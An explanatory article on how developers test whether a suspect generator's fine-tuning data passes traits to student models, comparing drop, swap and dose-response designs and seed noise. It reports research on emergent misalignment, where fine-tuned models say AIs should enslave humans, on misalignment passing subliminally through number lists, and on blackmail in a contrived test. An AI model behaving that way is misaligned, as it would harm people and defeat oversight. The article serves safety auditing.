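# Comparing AI models trained with and without a suspect generator's data

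## What is compared, and why train two students?

To build an assistant, developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, from which it learns language and general knowledge. They then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they train the model to imitate the responses, or completions, in a collection of prompt-response pairs. Another AI model, called the generator or teacher, writes many of these completions. The model that trains on them is called the student.

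Besides the skill the developer wanted, a student can pick up traits from its generator. A trait is a measurable behavioural tendency, such as naming a certain animal as its favourite, refusing harmless questions or giving harmful answers. Fine-tuning data matters a good deal for such traits. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of the safety-relevant properties of Gemini, Google's model family, seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

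A developer who suspects that a generator has a bad trait can test how its text affects a student by training two sibling students. Both start from the same model and use the same recipe, but only one is trained with the suspect generator's data. The developer then compares how they behave.

### How a synthetic instruction dataset comes about

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one such dataset in detail. The team first collected prompts: maths problems from the earlier open dataset OpenThoughts3, coding tasks from several collections, real user conversations, and safety prompts from its previous project. It then gathered completions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, finished the incomplete maths solutions, wrote up to 16 answers to each of many coding prompts, and answered prompts testing precise instruction-following.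 DeepSeek R1 answered the chat and safety prompts. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases, which the team used to remove code that did not work.

The team then removed unfinished reasoning, wrong answers and heavy repetition. To guard against the students visibly inheriting the generator's traits, it also removed mentions of other model developers, and reasoning that contained too many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. About 2.27 million examples remained for the smaller of the two models, which was trained on them twice.

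So even this one dataset has several generators, partly because the team reused completions that came with older datasets. Such reuse is common. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reconstructed the ancestry of 83 widely used open datasets, including one that kept another's questions and paired them with new reasoning from a stronger model. Developers also mix generators on purpose. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) drew on pools of solutions from as many as twelve models to improve how well models generalize after reinforcement learning. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes information about where datasets come from as scattered across papers, repositories and blogs, and rarely in a standard form. This is a practical obstacle, since researchers can't withhold a generator's examples without knowing which ones they are.

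Developers already run sibling comparisons to choose their training mixtures. For *Olmo 3*, the developers trained one model on a base set of 100,000 examples, and others on that set plus up to 100,000 examples from a single category. Adding one category of instruction-following examples raised the score on IFEval, a test of obeying precise instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. An audit for inherited traits uses the same experiment but measures behaviour instead of ability.

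### How a trait gets from generator to student

The simplest way for a trait to pass from generator to student is through visible content. A generator that refuses chemistry questions writes refusals, and the student imitates them. The trait can also be hard to see in the data. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* lists as one candidate explanation that very mild instances of a trait get past the filter and lead to obvious ones in the student.

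Visible content can also have effects far outside its own subject. The best-known case comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where every completion contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, saying for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning. Broad misbehaviour that results from fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

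Betley and colleagues also trained control models, whose results suggest that traits can pass to a student through style and persona. One control was trained on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The team hypothesizes that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the text of its answers. On this view, the student adopts the sort of character that would have written all the completions, along with that character's other traits. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish. Google DeepMind found that three traits of Gemini responded differently to a change of generator, which counts against a single "Gemini-ness" that a student either has or lacks.

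### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models through data that has no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) named this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) saying that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every completion that was not a well-formed list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A copy trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt showed no comparable shift.

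Misalignment passed to students in the same way. When the generator was a GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, its students gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, against less than 1% for students of well-behaved generators. This happened even though the team had removed 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666, from the data. Students trained on the misaligned generator's correct and harmless-looking maths reasoning gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

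In these experiments the effect appeared reliably only when generator and student had the same or a closely matched starting model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified version, the student minimises squared error, and the generator's weights differ from those of the shared starting model by a small change $\Delta$. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small weight changes. The generator's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, and one small training step moves the student's weights in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The inner product of that step with $\Delta$ is $\|J\Delta\|^2$, which is never negative. So the student moves towards the generator, or at worst gets no closer, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails if the starting models differ, because $\Delta$ no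 longer describes the gap between student and generator. The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many steps on sampled text.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most concrete account so far of what the student learns. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that, when added while the model runs, pushes its behaviour towards some trait. The team measured how an animal-loving system prompt shifts the generator's activity on average, and how fine-tuning on the generator's numbers shifts the student's. The two directions became closely aligned during training, while a student trained on neutral numbers showed almost no alignment. Two interventions support a causal reading. Removing the direction from the generator while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer,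 and undoing the change along the learned direction in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

The account also explains why some traits pass and others do not. Across 16 animals, students mostly acquired the traits whose vectors could steer the untrained model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither steering nor training had any effect. Because two models represent the same concept along different directions, a vector from one model helps little in predicting the other's numbers. Blank and colleagues do not claim a full explanation. They mainly studied generators given their trait through a system prompt, and on the Qwen model the vector reproduced only part of the effect.

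Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal transfer is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on open models uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues found that transfer rises and then falls as those matrices grow, and that it vanishes when training updates all the weights. Transfer also depends on context. In one configuration, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the system prompt from training, and in 12.9% when the test used none; the untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw no subliminal transfer under full fine-tuning. These results make transfer look fragile, at least in small open models. They are weaker evidence about the GPT models, because OpenAI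 does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

It is also unclear whether the student acquires a preference or just becomes more likely to mention owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) objects that using generators that favour the animal cannot distinguish the two. Blank and colleagues remark that the model never says "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference.

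### Why not read the data, or test the generator?

Both are cheaper than training two models, and both are worth doing. Neither shows what a student will learn.

Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait by inspecting the most frequent outputs by hand, having a language model judge the data, and putting the examples into a model's prompt to see whether its answers would shift. None of these checks reliably revealed it. Reading the data is little more useful when the problem is visible. A reviewer of the insecure code would find the security holes, but would be unlikely to predict that a model trained on it would give answers about enslaving humanity, or that changing the prompts would prevent them. Removing the examples that look bad isn't a safe solution either, because a student trained on the rest often still acquires the trait.

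More sophisticated analysis of the text can sometimes reveal a hidden trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the system prompt that best accounts for a set of number lists, and in 18 of 20 runs the prompt they recovered named the right animal. But the method also recovered the trait from datasets that left the student unchanged. When Hu and colleagues changed how the student was trained, for example by updating only its word embeddings, the trait appeared in models that had shown no sign of it. So even when the text contains the signal, whether a student picks up the trait depends on how it is trained.

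Testing only the generator can miss a trait that its students learn. An auditor who questioned GPT-4.1 nano without the owl prompt would get owls as the answer 12% of the time and find nothing odd, because the prompt was present only while the model wrote the numbers. Even when the auditor tests the right generator in the right state, its scores can differ from its students'. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on completions that different generators had written for the same 10,000 prompts. The traits tested included date confusion, where a model doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The students' scores broadly followed those of their generators, but the generators scored higher than their students on date confusion and lower on blackmail. Testing the generators alone would therefore have overstated the first problem and understated the second.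 In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), Zhao and Zhong also report that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the generator's.

Testing only the student trained on the suspect data is not enough, because a bad score could come from the starting model, the other data, or fine-tuning itself. The second student has the same starting model, other data, and fine-tuning, but is trained without the suspect data.

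### The effect, defined

Let $B(T)$ be the expected rate of a behaviour in a student after training on the set $T$. "Expected" means averaged over seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Write $S$ for the suspect data and $D$ for the rest. The effect of the suspect data is

$$B(D \cup S) - B(D),$$

with the starting model, the training recipe and the test prompts held fixed.

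In an invented example, a developer has 50,000 training examples, 8,000 of them from a generator with a reputation for refusing harmless medical questions. The developer trains one student on all 50,000 and a second on only the 42,000 from other sources, then asks each the same 1,000 harmless medical questions. The first student refuses 120 and the second refuses 30. The estimated effect of the suspect data is 12% minus 3%, or 9 percentage points.

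If the starting model refused 5%, a developer without a sibling model would see a rise from 5% to 12% and might attribute those 7 points to the suspect generator. Comparison with the sibling shows that the rest of the data alone lowers refusals to 3%, so the suspect data accounts for 9 points.

The formula compares averages over many possible runs, and one run of each student only estimates them. The result is also specific to the combination of $S$, $D$ and starting model. For example, the owl numbers that affected GPT-4.1 nano would not reliably affect a model from another family. Leaving $S$ out removes its prompts along with its completions, so some experimenters keep the prompts and have a different model answer them.

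### From one example to a whole source

Statisticians have long measured the influence of an observation by refitting a model without it. In machine learning, this is called leave-one-out retraining, which compares a model trained on all the data with one trained on all but a single example. Repeating this for each of millions of examples would take too much compute, so researchers turned to estimates. Koh and Liang's influence functions (2017) use gradients to approximate how the trained model would change if one example counted for slightly less. Ilyas and colleagues (2022) train many models, each on a random subset of the data, then fit a simple function, called a datamodel, that predicts a model's behaviour from the list of examples in its subset.

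Both belong to training data attribution, which tries to estimate how much given examples contributed to a behaviour. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), such a method predicts that a model trained without certain examples will no longer show the behaviour, but retraining a large model to check this is prohibitively expensive.

The sibling comparison does retrain, which is practical because it tests a whole source at once. Testing a whole source also suits inherited traits. If any few thousand of a generator's completions are enough to pass on a trait, removing a handful changes nothing, so no single example appears responsible. Google DeepMind makes this argument against example-level attribution for such cases. An experiment by Yu and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They taught a model made-up facts and used attribution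 methods to look for the documents responsible. A standard method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when fifty did. Withholding the whole source avoids this problem but gives less detail. In the invented example, the developer learns that the 8,000 completions raised the refusal rate, but not which of them did it.

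## What should the second student be trained on instead?

A developer who withholds a whole source must decide what, if anything, to replace it with. The choice affects what the comparison measures, and it can change the resulting numbers even when the withheld data is the same.

In this invented example, a suspect generator wrote the completions for 20,000 of a dataset's 100,000 examples. Users have complained that this generator agrees with false claims. The developer gives each student 1,000 test prompts in which the user asserts something false, and counts the answers that agree. The starting model agrees 10% of the time. Students train in batches of 100 and go through their data twice, except in the step-matched arm. Reference generators A and B are models that answer the suspect prompts in place of the suspect generator. The rates represent averages over many runs, so differences between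 them aren't due to chance.

| Arm | Training data | Steps | Agrees with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80,000 other + 20,000 suspect | 2,000 | 14% |
| Drop | 80,000 other | 1,600 | 9% |
| Drop, steps matched | 80,000 other | 2,000 | 10% |
| Random removal | 64,000 other + 16,000 suspect | 1,600 | 13% |
| Swap, reference A | 80,000 other + 20,000 by A | 2,000 | 6% |
| Swap, reference B | 80,000 other + 20,000 by B | 2,000 | 8% |
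| Half swap | 80,000 other + 10,000 suspect + 10,000 by A | 2,000 | 12% |
| Suspect only | 20,000 suspect | 400 | 21% |

As before, $S$ is the suspect data and $D$ is the rest. $S_r$ is the prompts from $S$ with completions by a reference generator $r$.

### Dropping the suspect examples

The plain drop comparison estimates

$$B(D \cup S) - B(D),$$

which is 14% minus 9%, or 5 points. It tells the developer what would happen if they deleted the source and changed nothing else. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define the same quantity for models that make predictions from tables of data. They warn that it depends on the training procedure, and that the effects of separate subsets need not add up, for instance when either of two sources is enough to produce a trait.

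The second student also differs from the first in ways unrelated to the generator. It was trained on 20,000 fewer examples, for 400 fewer steps, and on none of the suspect prompts.

The developer can remove the difference in steps by training the second student for longer. If $B_n(T)$ is the rate after $n$ steps on $T$, the estimate becomes

$$B_{2000}(D \cup S) - B_{2000}(D),$$

or 4 points. The developer learns whether the effect survives when both students get the same amount of training. The price is repetition, since the second student now goes through its data 2.5 times instead of twice. That matters little when the removed share is small. Bouadi and colleagues kept the number of updates constant, and by their settings each of their 5,000 training tasks came up about 24 times; removing 5% of the tasks raised that to about 25.

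If removing the suspect generator's data leaves a much smaller dataset, training the second student for the same number of steps means repeating the remaining examples more often, which can itself change scores substantially. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on nested subsets of the Olmo 3 data, always for 51,200 updates. One pass over 51,200 examples gave 17.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Two passes over half as many gave 28.1%, and sixteen passes over 3,200 gave 42.3%. Repetition can also lower scores. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's score for following precise instructions fell from 0.73 after two passes over one dataset to 0.34 after eight. So if the suspect generator wrote most of the data, matching the steps removes a difference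 in training length but adds a difference in repetition, and the developer should report results both with and without matched steps.

Another control removes an equal number of random examples. Let $R$ be a random subset of the full data with as many examples as $S$. The estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[B((D \cup S) \setminus R)\big] - B(D),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over several random choices. In the table this is 13% minus 9%, again 4 points. It shows whether losing these particular examples matters more than losing any 20,000. The two students have the same number of examples and steps, but the random arm also loses about 4,000 suspect examples and 16,000 others. The developer is really comparing two mixtures of equal size, one with 16,000 suspect examples and one with none.

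Bouadi and colleagues used this control to check an attribution method. Removing the 5% of tasks that the method ranked highest lowered a classification score by 0.013, while removing random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four sets. Without the random sets, a reader could not tell whether the 0.013 drop was larger than the drop from having less data.

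The control also works on parts of examples. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained students on answers from two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to accept a risk of harm to people. In one pair of students, the rates of avoiding harm were 27.7 points apart. Tang and Yen then excluded from training the roughly 2% of positions where the two versions would have chosen different words, and the gap shrank to 19.6 points. Excluding the same number of random positions instead left a gap of 27.1 points, so the loss of training text alone does not explain the change.

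None of these controls restores the missing prompts.

### Keeping the prompts and replacing the completions

In a swap comparison, the second student keeps the suspect prompts and learns a reference generator's answers to them. The estimate is

$$B(D \cup S) - B(D \cup S_r).$$

With reference A, the difference is 14% minus 6%, or 8 points. Both students train on the same prompts, with the same number of examples and steps, so the difference must come from the completions.

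Why is this larger than the 5 points from the drop comparison? Adding and subtracting the swap arm gives

$$B(D \cup S) - B(D) = \big[B(D \cup S) - B(D \cup S_r)\big] + \big[B(D \cup S_r) - B(D)\big].$$

The first bracket is the swap effect, 8 points. The second is the effect of adding the prompts with A's answers, 6% minus 9%, or minus 3 points. Perhaps many of the suspect prompts contain false claims, and A corrects them. The student trained on A's answers would then learn to correct false claims from examples that the student in the drop arm never sees. The drop comparison adds the two effects and gives 5 points, so a developer who ran only the drop comparison would underestimate how much the suspect completions matter relative to A's.

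Prompts can affect behaviour even when the answers are good. Google DeepMind gives the example of a model trained only on trick questions, which might generalize strangely even if a perfect model wrote every answer. But no experiment can measure the effect of the prompts alone, because in supervised fine-tuning the student learns from completions. With reference B, the same 5 points split into 6 and minus 1.

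A developer who plans to delete the source needs the drop comparison. One who plans to regenerate the answers with another model, or who wants to establish whether this generator's writing causes the trait, needs the swap. Developers make both kinds of change in practice. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 team reused an existing reasoning dataset but kept only samples that Meta's Llama models had not touched, which amounts to a drop. The team also rebuilt a mathematics dataset with Qwen3 in place of Llama. This is close to a swap, although the team did it to use a model with a more permissive licence.

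A swap changes everything about the completions, including properties the developer may not care about, most obviously length. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), Rawat, Chen and colleagues gave the same reasoning prompts to many models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 290 words on average, GPT-OSS-120B 1,800, DeepSeek R1 5,086 and Qwen3-8B 8,370. The long outputs were mostly reasoning; R1's final answers averaged only 284 words.

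Such differences can change how much of the training comes from the source. If the suspect completions average 5,100 words and the other 80,000 average 500, the suspect data is 20% of the examples but 72% of the words. Replacing it with answers from a reference that writes 300 words each cuts the share of words to 13%. Where every word counts equally in training, the second student then learns mostly from $D$, and its behaviour could change for that reason alone. Rawat and colleagues cut every output at 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before training their students. A developer could also choose a reference of similar length, or remove the reasoning from both sets.

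The training sets can also differ in how many answers are correct, and Tang and Yen controlled for this. They kept only questions that every version of their generator had answered correctly at least once, then used each version's first correct answer, so all students trained on the same questions with correct answers. This makes the comparison cleaner but limits it to questions that all the versions could solve.

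Sampling settings, such as the temperature that controls how random a model's word choices are, seem to have little effect on how strongly a student moves towards its generator. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes an experiment in which three generators rewrote their training responses under identical settings. The students still moved towards their own generators about as strongly as before (0.163 against 0.167 on a measure of similarity).

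Having a third model rewrite both sets of completions can equalize their format, but it also adds the rewriter's own tendencies. When Tang and Yen had Ministral-8B rewrite the answers of the unmodified Qwen3-32B, a student trained on them avoided harm 14.5 points less often than before training. When Granite-4.1-8B did the rewriting, the same kind of student avoided harm 18.6 points more often. The difference between students trained on answers from the two altered versions persisted with every rewriter, so a comparison between students that share a rewriter is more trustworthy than either student's score alone.

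### The analogy with activation patching

Google DeepMind defends swapping by comparing it to activation patching, a method for finding which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one set of activations with the saved values. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark.

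The older alternative is to set the activations to zero. This also removes information the two prompts share, such as that the sentence is in English and about a location. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) adds that zero is an arbitrary value that can push the network into a state it never normally reaches.

In the analogy, a training run corresponds to a run of the model, the completions to its activations, and the student's test score to its output. Dropping examples corresponds to setting activations to zero. A student trained without any coding examples, for instance, is unusual in many ways besides lacking the suspect generator's influence. If the developer drops most of the data, the student may also overfit the little that remains. Replacing the completions avoids both problems, however many are replaced. Google DeepMind also expects replacement to change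 the student more than removal does, because the student learns something else from the new completions. In its experiments with Gemini, having a different generator answer a small set of prompts could remove a trait even when dropping the same prompts hardly affected it.

The patching literature also suggests running the experiment in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between inserting altered activations into a normal run, which shows what is necessary for a behaviour, and inserting normal activations into an altered run, which shows what is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can produce a behaviour alone, replacing one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. A developer who suspects that the medical prompts carry a trait can likewise use A's answers for those prompts only in one arm, and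 in another keep the suspect's answers to the medical prompts and use A's for all the other prompts the suspect answered.

The analogy has limits. Patching an activation leaves the network's weights unchanged, while swapping completions changes them over thousands of steps. Completions also differ in length, style, accuracy and opinion all at once, so swapping a set of them is much less precise than changing one landmark. And developers do delete data, whereas nobody deploys a network with activations set to zero. The drop comparison is therefore a legitimate way to measure what deleting the data would do, even if it is a poor way to isolate a generator's influence.

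Swapping the suspect for a reference cannot reveal a trait they share, because the trait cancels out of the comparison. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a similar limit in patching. Exchanging Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt locates the parts of the model that tell the two apart, but not the parts that handle political leaders in general.

### The reference generator has traits too

The main weakness of swapping is that the estimate $B(D \cup S) - B(D \cup S_r)$ compares two generators without a neutral point to measure either against. An 8-point difference between the suspect and A could mean that the suspect makes students agreeable, that A makes them unusually willing to contradict, or some of both.

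A second reference helps show whether the suspect or the first reference is unusual. In the example, A's student agrees with false claims 6% of the time and B's 8%, against 14% for the suspect's. Because the two references give similar results, the developer has grounds for blaming the suspect. If B's student had scored 13%, A would have been the outlier. A third reference makes the pattern clearer, especially when the first two disagree.

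It is better to train one student per reference than a single student on a mixture, because separate students let the developer see how much the references differ. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) draws a related distinction for activations, between inserting the average of several values and inserting each value separately and averaging the effects.

That spread is a useful baseline for judging other differences. *A balloon effect* (Kim and Choi, 2026) compared number lists from a model told to love some animal with lists from the same model under a neutral prompt. Even two neutral prompts produced lists that differed in 8 to 40 features, such as how often a given digit appeared in a given position. Kim and Choi therefore counted a difference as a trace of the trait only if it was larger than the differences between neutral versions. They were comparing texts, but the same reasoning applies to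 students.

To measure the influence of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind used three references on its 10,000 prompts, namely Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 and the completions that came with the Olmo 3 data. It included Kimi and GLM to check that the results did not come from some quirk of the Olmo completions. This was sensible because the Olmo completions had passed the Olmo team's filters, while the other models each wrote a single answer per prompt.

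The best reference is the suspect generator without the suspected trait, because everything else about the writing stays nearly the same. The owl experiment used the same model without its prompt, and Tang and Yen used the unmodified Qwen3-32B. One set of students avoided harm in 31.0% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting version, 45.6% after learning from the unmodified model and 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding version. Without the unmodified model, Tang and Yen would have seen the gap of about 28 points between the other two students, but not that both altered versions had contributed to it.

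An outside auditor rarely has such a model and must choose among public ones, many of which are related. In the records that Adhikesaven and colleagues traced, Qwen models directly shaped the training of 167 later models and datasets, Llama models 157 and DeepSeek models 81. Rawat and colleagues found signs that QwQ-32B had learned from DeepSeek R1's outputs, although they call this evidence preliminary. If R1 were the suspect, QwQ-32B would be a risky reference because it might have inherited the trait. Two references from one family may also agree because both inherited it.

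Students also learn more from some references than from others. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* (2025) compares students of three generators on the AIME 2024 competition, where they scored 84.3, 79.4 and 70.9. A weaker student may show less of a trait because it cannot carry out the behaviour. Google DeepMind thinks this is probably why the ordinary Olmo model does not blackmail, and it separately measured whether models noticed the opportunity. The student's own model family matters too. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026), a small Llama model gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, and did worse on two benchmarks. Developers should therefore report an ability test alongside the trait test for every arm, and include at least one reference from outside the student's family.

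### Replacing a fraction, or training on the suspect data alone

The developer can also replace only some of the suspect completions. Let $S^{(p)}$ contain the suspect generator's completions for a random fraction $p$ of the prompts and the reference's for the rest. The quantity

$$B(D \cup S^{(p)}) - B(D \cup S_r)$$

traces a dose-response curve as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. In the example, half the suspect completions produce a rate of 12%, which is 6 of the full 8 points. A straight line would have given 10%. A curve that rises this early warns the developer that removing half the source will achieve little.

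Google DeepMind drew dose-response curves for Gemini by choosing at random which generator answered each prompt, and compared them with the straight line between the endpoints. Tang and Yen used nested sets, in which each smaller dose was a subset of the next larger one, so that neighbouring points differed as little as possible. When they replaced 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the harm-accepting completions with those of the unmodified model, one student's rate of avoiding harm was 31.0%, 39.3%, 47.4%, 49.2% and 45.6%. The general rise supports a causal reading, because an accident in one run would be unlikely to produce it. The dip at the end may be noise. A dose-response curve has the same confounds as the full swap: if the suspect generator writes longer answers, answer length rises along with the trait.

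The last design trains a student on the suspect data alone. It estimates

$$B(S) - B(\varnothing),$$

where $B(\varnothing)$ is the rate of the starting model without further training. In the example this is 21% minus 10%, or 11 points. It shows whether the suspect data can produce the trait by itself, and at 400 steps it is cheap. But the comparison also includes the effects of fine-tuning as such, on a small set with a narrow range of prompts. Training another student on $S_r$ alone and computing $B(S) - B(S_r)$ removes most of that problem. Neither version shows what the suspect data does when mixed with $D$, so a suspect-only result can mislead in both directions.

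### What to hold fixed

Whichever design the developer chooses, the arms should differ only in the intended way. The following should stay the same:

- the exact starting model, since even a close relative may respond differently to the same text;
- the other data $D$, and as far as possible the order of the examples;
- the prompts (in a swap), including system prompts and formatting. If one generator fails to give a usable answer, the developer should remove that prompt from every arm;
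- the batch size, the number of steps and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large each update is. Many schedules shrink the updates towards the end of a run, so a shorter run also changes the size of the updates along the way;
- the fine-tuning method, including the size of the LoRA matrices, on which subliminal transfer depends;
- the way generators produce completions: sampling settings, attempts per prompt, filters, length limits, and whether the reasoning stays in;
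- the test prompts, the system prompt during testing, and the grader.

The developer should also pair the seeds across arms, which reduces noise.

However, matching the two datasets too closely can hide the trait being tested. Suppose the suspected trait is refusing harmless questions. A filter that keeps only correct answers deletes the refusals from the suspect data, and the two students may then behave alike because the filter has removed the most direct way to learn the trait. A length limit does the same if the trait is a habit of adding warnings at the end of answers. Before matching a property, the developer should ask whether a student could learn the trait through it. If so, the developer needs two swap comparisons, one with the property left as the generators produced it and one with it matched.

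## How large must a difference be before it counts?

The rates in the last example were averages over many training runs. In practice, a developer trains each student once or a few times and tests it on a limited set of prompts, so part of any difference between students is due to chance.

### Prompts and training runs

Chance enters in two ways. The test prompts may happen to favour one student, and a training run may happen to turn out unusually.

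In the first invented example, two students refused 12% and 3% of 1,000 harmless medical questions. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{1000} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{1000}} \approx 0.012,$$

so a 95% interval around the 9 points extends about 2.3 points either way. This tells the developer how much the result might change if the same two students answered another 1,000 questions. It says nothing about how much it might change if the developer trained both students again with new seeds.

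Suppose refusal rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 3 \approx 4.2$ points from training alone, and the interval grows to about 8.6 points either way. When most of the noise comes from training, adding questions barely narrows the interval. Asking 10,000 questions would only reduce it to 8.3 points, whereas training each student five times would reduce it to about 4.4.

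Random word choice in the answers also adds some noise. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran one safety test five times on the same model, and the results varied enough to affect a researcher's interpretation. Repeating the test takes little compute, so this noise is easy to reduce.

### How much a seed can change

In fine-tuning, the seed typically sets the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught models to reason in Greek and at first compared datasets and recipes by their scores in single runs. They then trained one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B three times, changing only the seed, and tested each one without any randomness in word choice. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard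 deviation of 4.4 points. The usual error bar for a test of 1,000 questions would have been 3.4 points either way. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, against 10% and 3% in the other runs, and its logic score fell to 35.6 from the mid-fifties. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think this looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. This matters for an audit because ignoring a requested format is itself a behaviour, and a developer with only one run per student could easily blame it on the data.

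Other behaviour hardly changed. All three runs reasoned in Greek on nearly every question, and the typical length of their reasoning was 132, 148 and 152 words. The lengths are better evidence of stability, because the language measure was at its maximum and had little room to vary. Since the same three runs were steady on one behaviour and erratic on another, the developer has to measure the noise separately for each behaviour.

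Safety traits can also vary with the random seed. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same general-purpose instructions with five seeds. After four passes over the data, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This was the most extreme of their settings, so the typical spread is smaller. Fine-tuning raised the share substantially in every setting they tried, so the direction of the effect did not depend on the seed.

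Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared the seed with other sources of variation. They gave each of 75 small pretrained models the same safety training twice, using a different seed to change only the order of the examples, and measured how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse harmful requests. Pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in that rate, differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for 19%, though this last figure is uncertain (interval 11% to 37%). Sibling students share a pretrained model, so differences between pretraining runs cannot bias the comparison. But the result may not hold for another model, even one pretrained on the same data.

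Developers rarely measure this noise. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and that the effect of seeds on behavioural measures is largely unexplored.

### How many runs?

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a trait's rate across seeds, and $\Delta$ the smallest effect the developer wants to be able to detect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number of runs $n$ needed for each student:

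$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits false alarms to 5%, and $z_\beta \approx 1.28$ gives a 90% chance of detecting an effect of size $\Delta$. With $\sigma = 4.4$, the numerator is $3.24 \times 4.4 \approx 14.3$. For the team's largest effect from a single comparison, 6.3 points, the formula gives $2 \times (14.3/6.3)^2 \approx 10.2$, or 11 runs per arm. An effect of 3.2 points requires about 40, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs. The team did not have the resources for either.

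Three runs are also too few to estimate $\sigma$ well. The 95% interval for the 4.4-point estimate is 2.3 to 27.7 points. With those limits in the formula, detecting the 6.3-point effect requires anywhere from 3 to about 400 runs per arm. A developer can use a three-seed pilot to spot a noisy trait, but it's a poor basis for choosing the number of runs.

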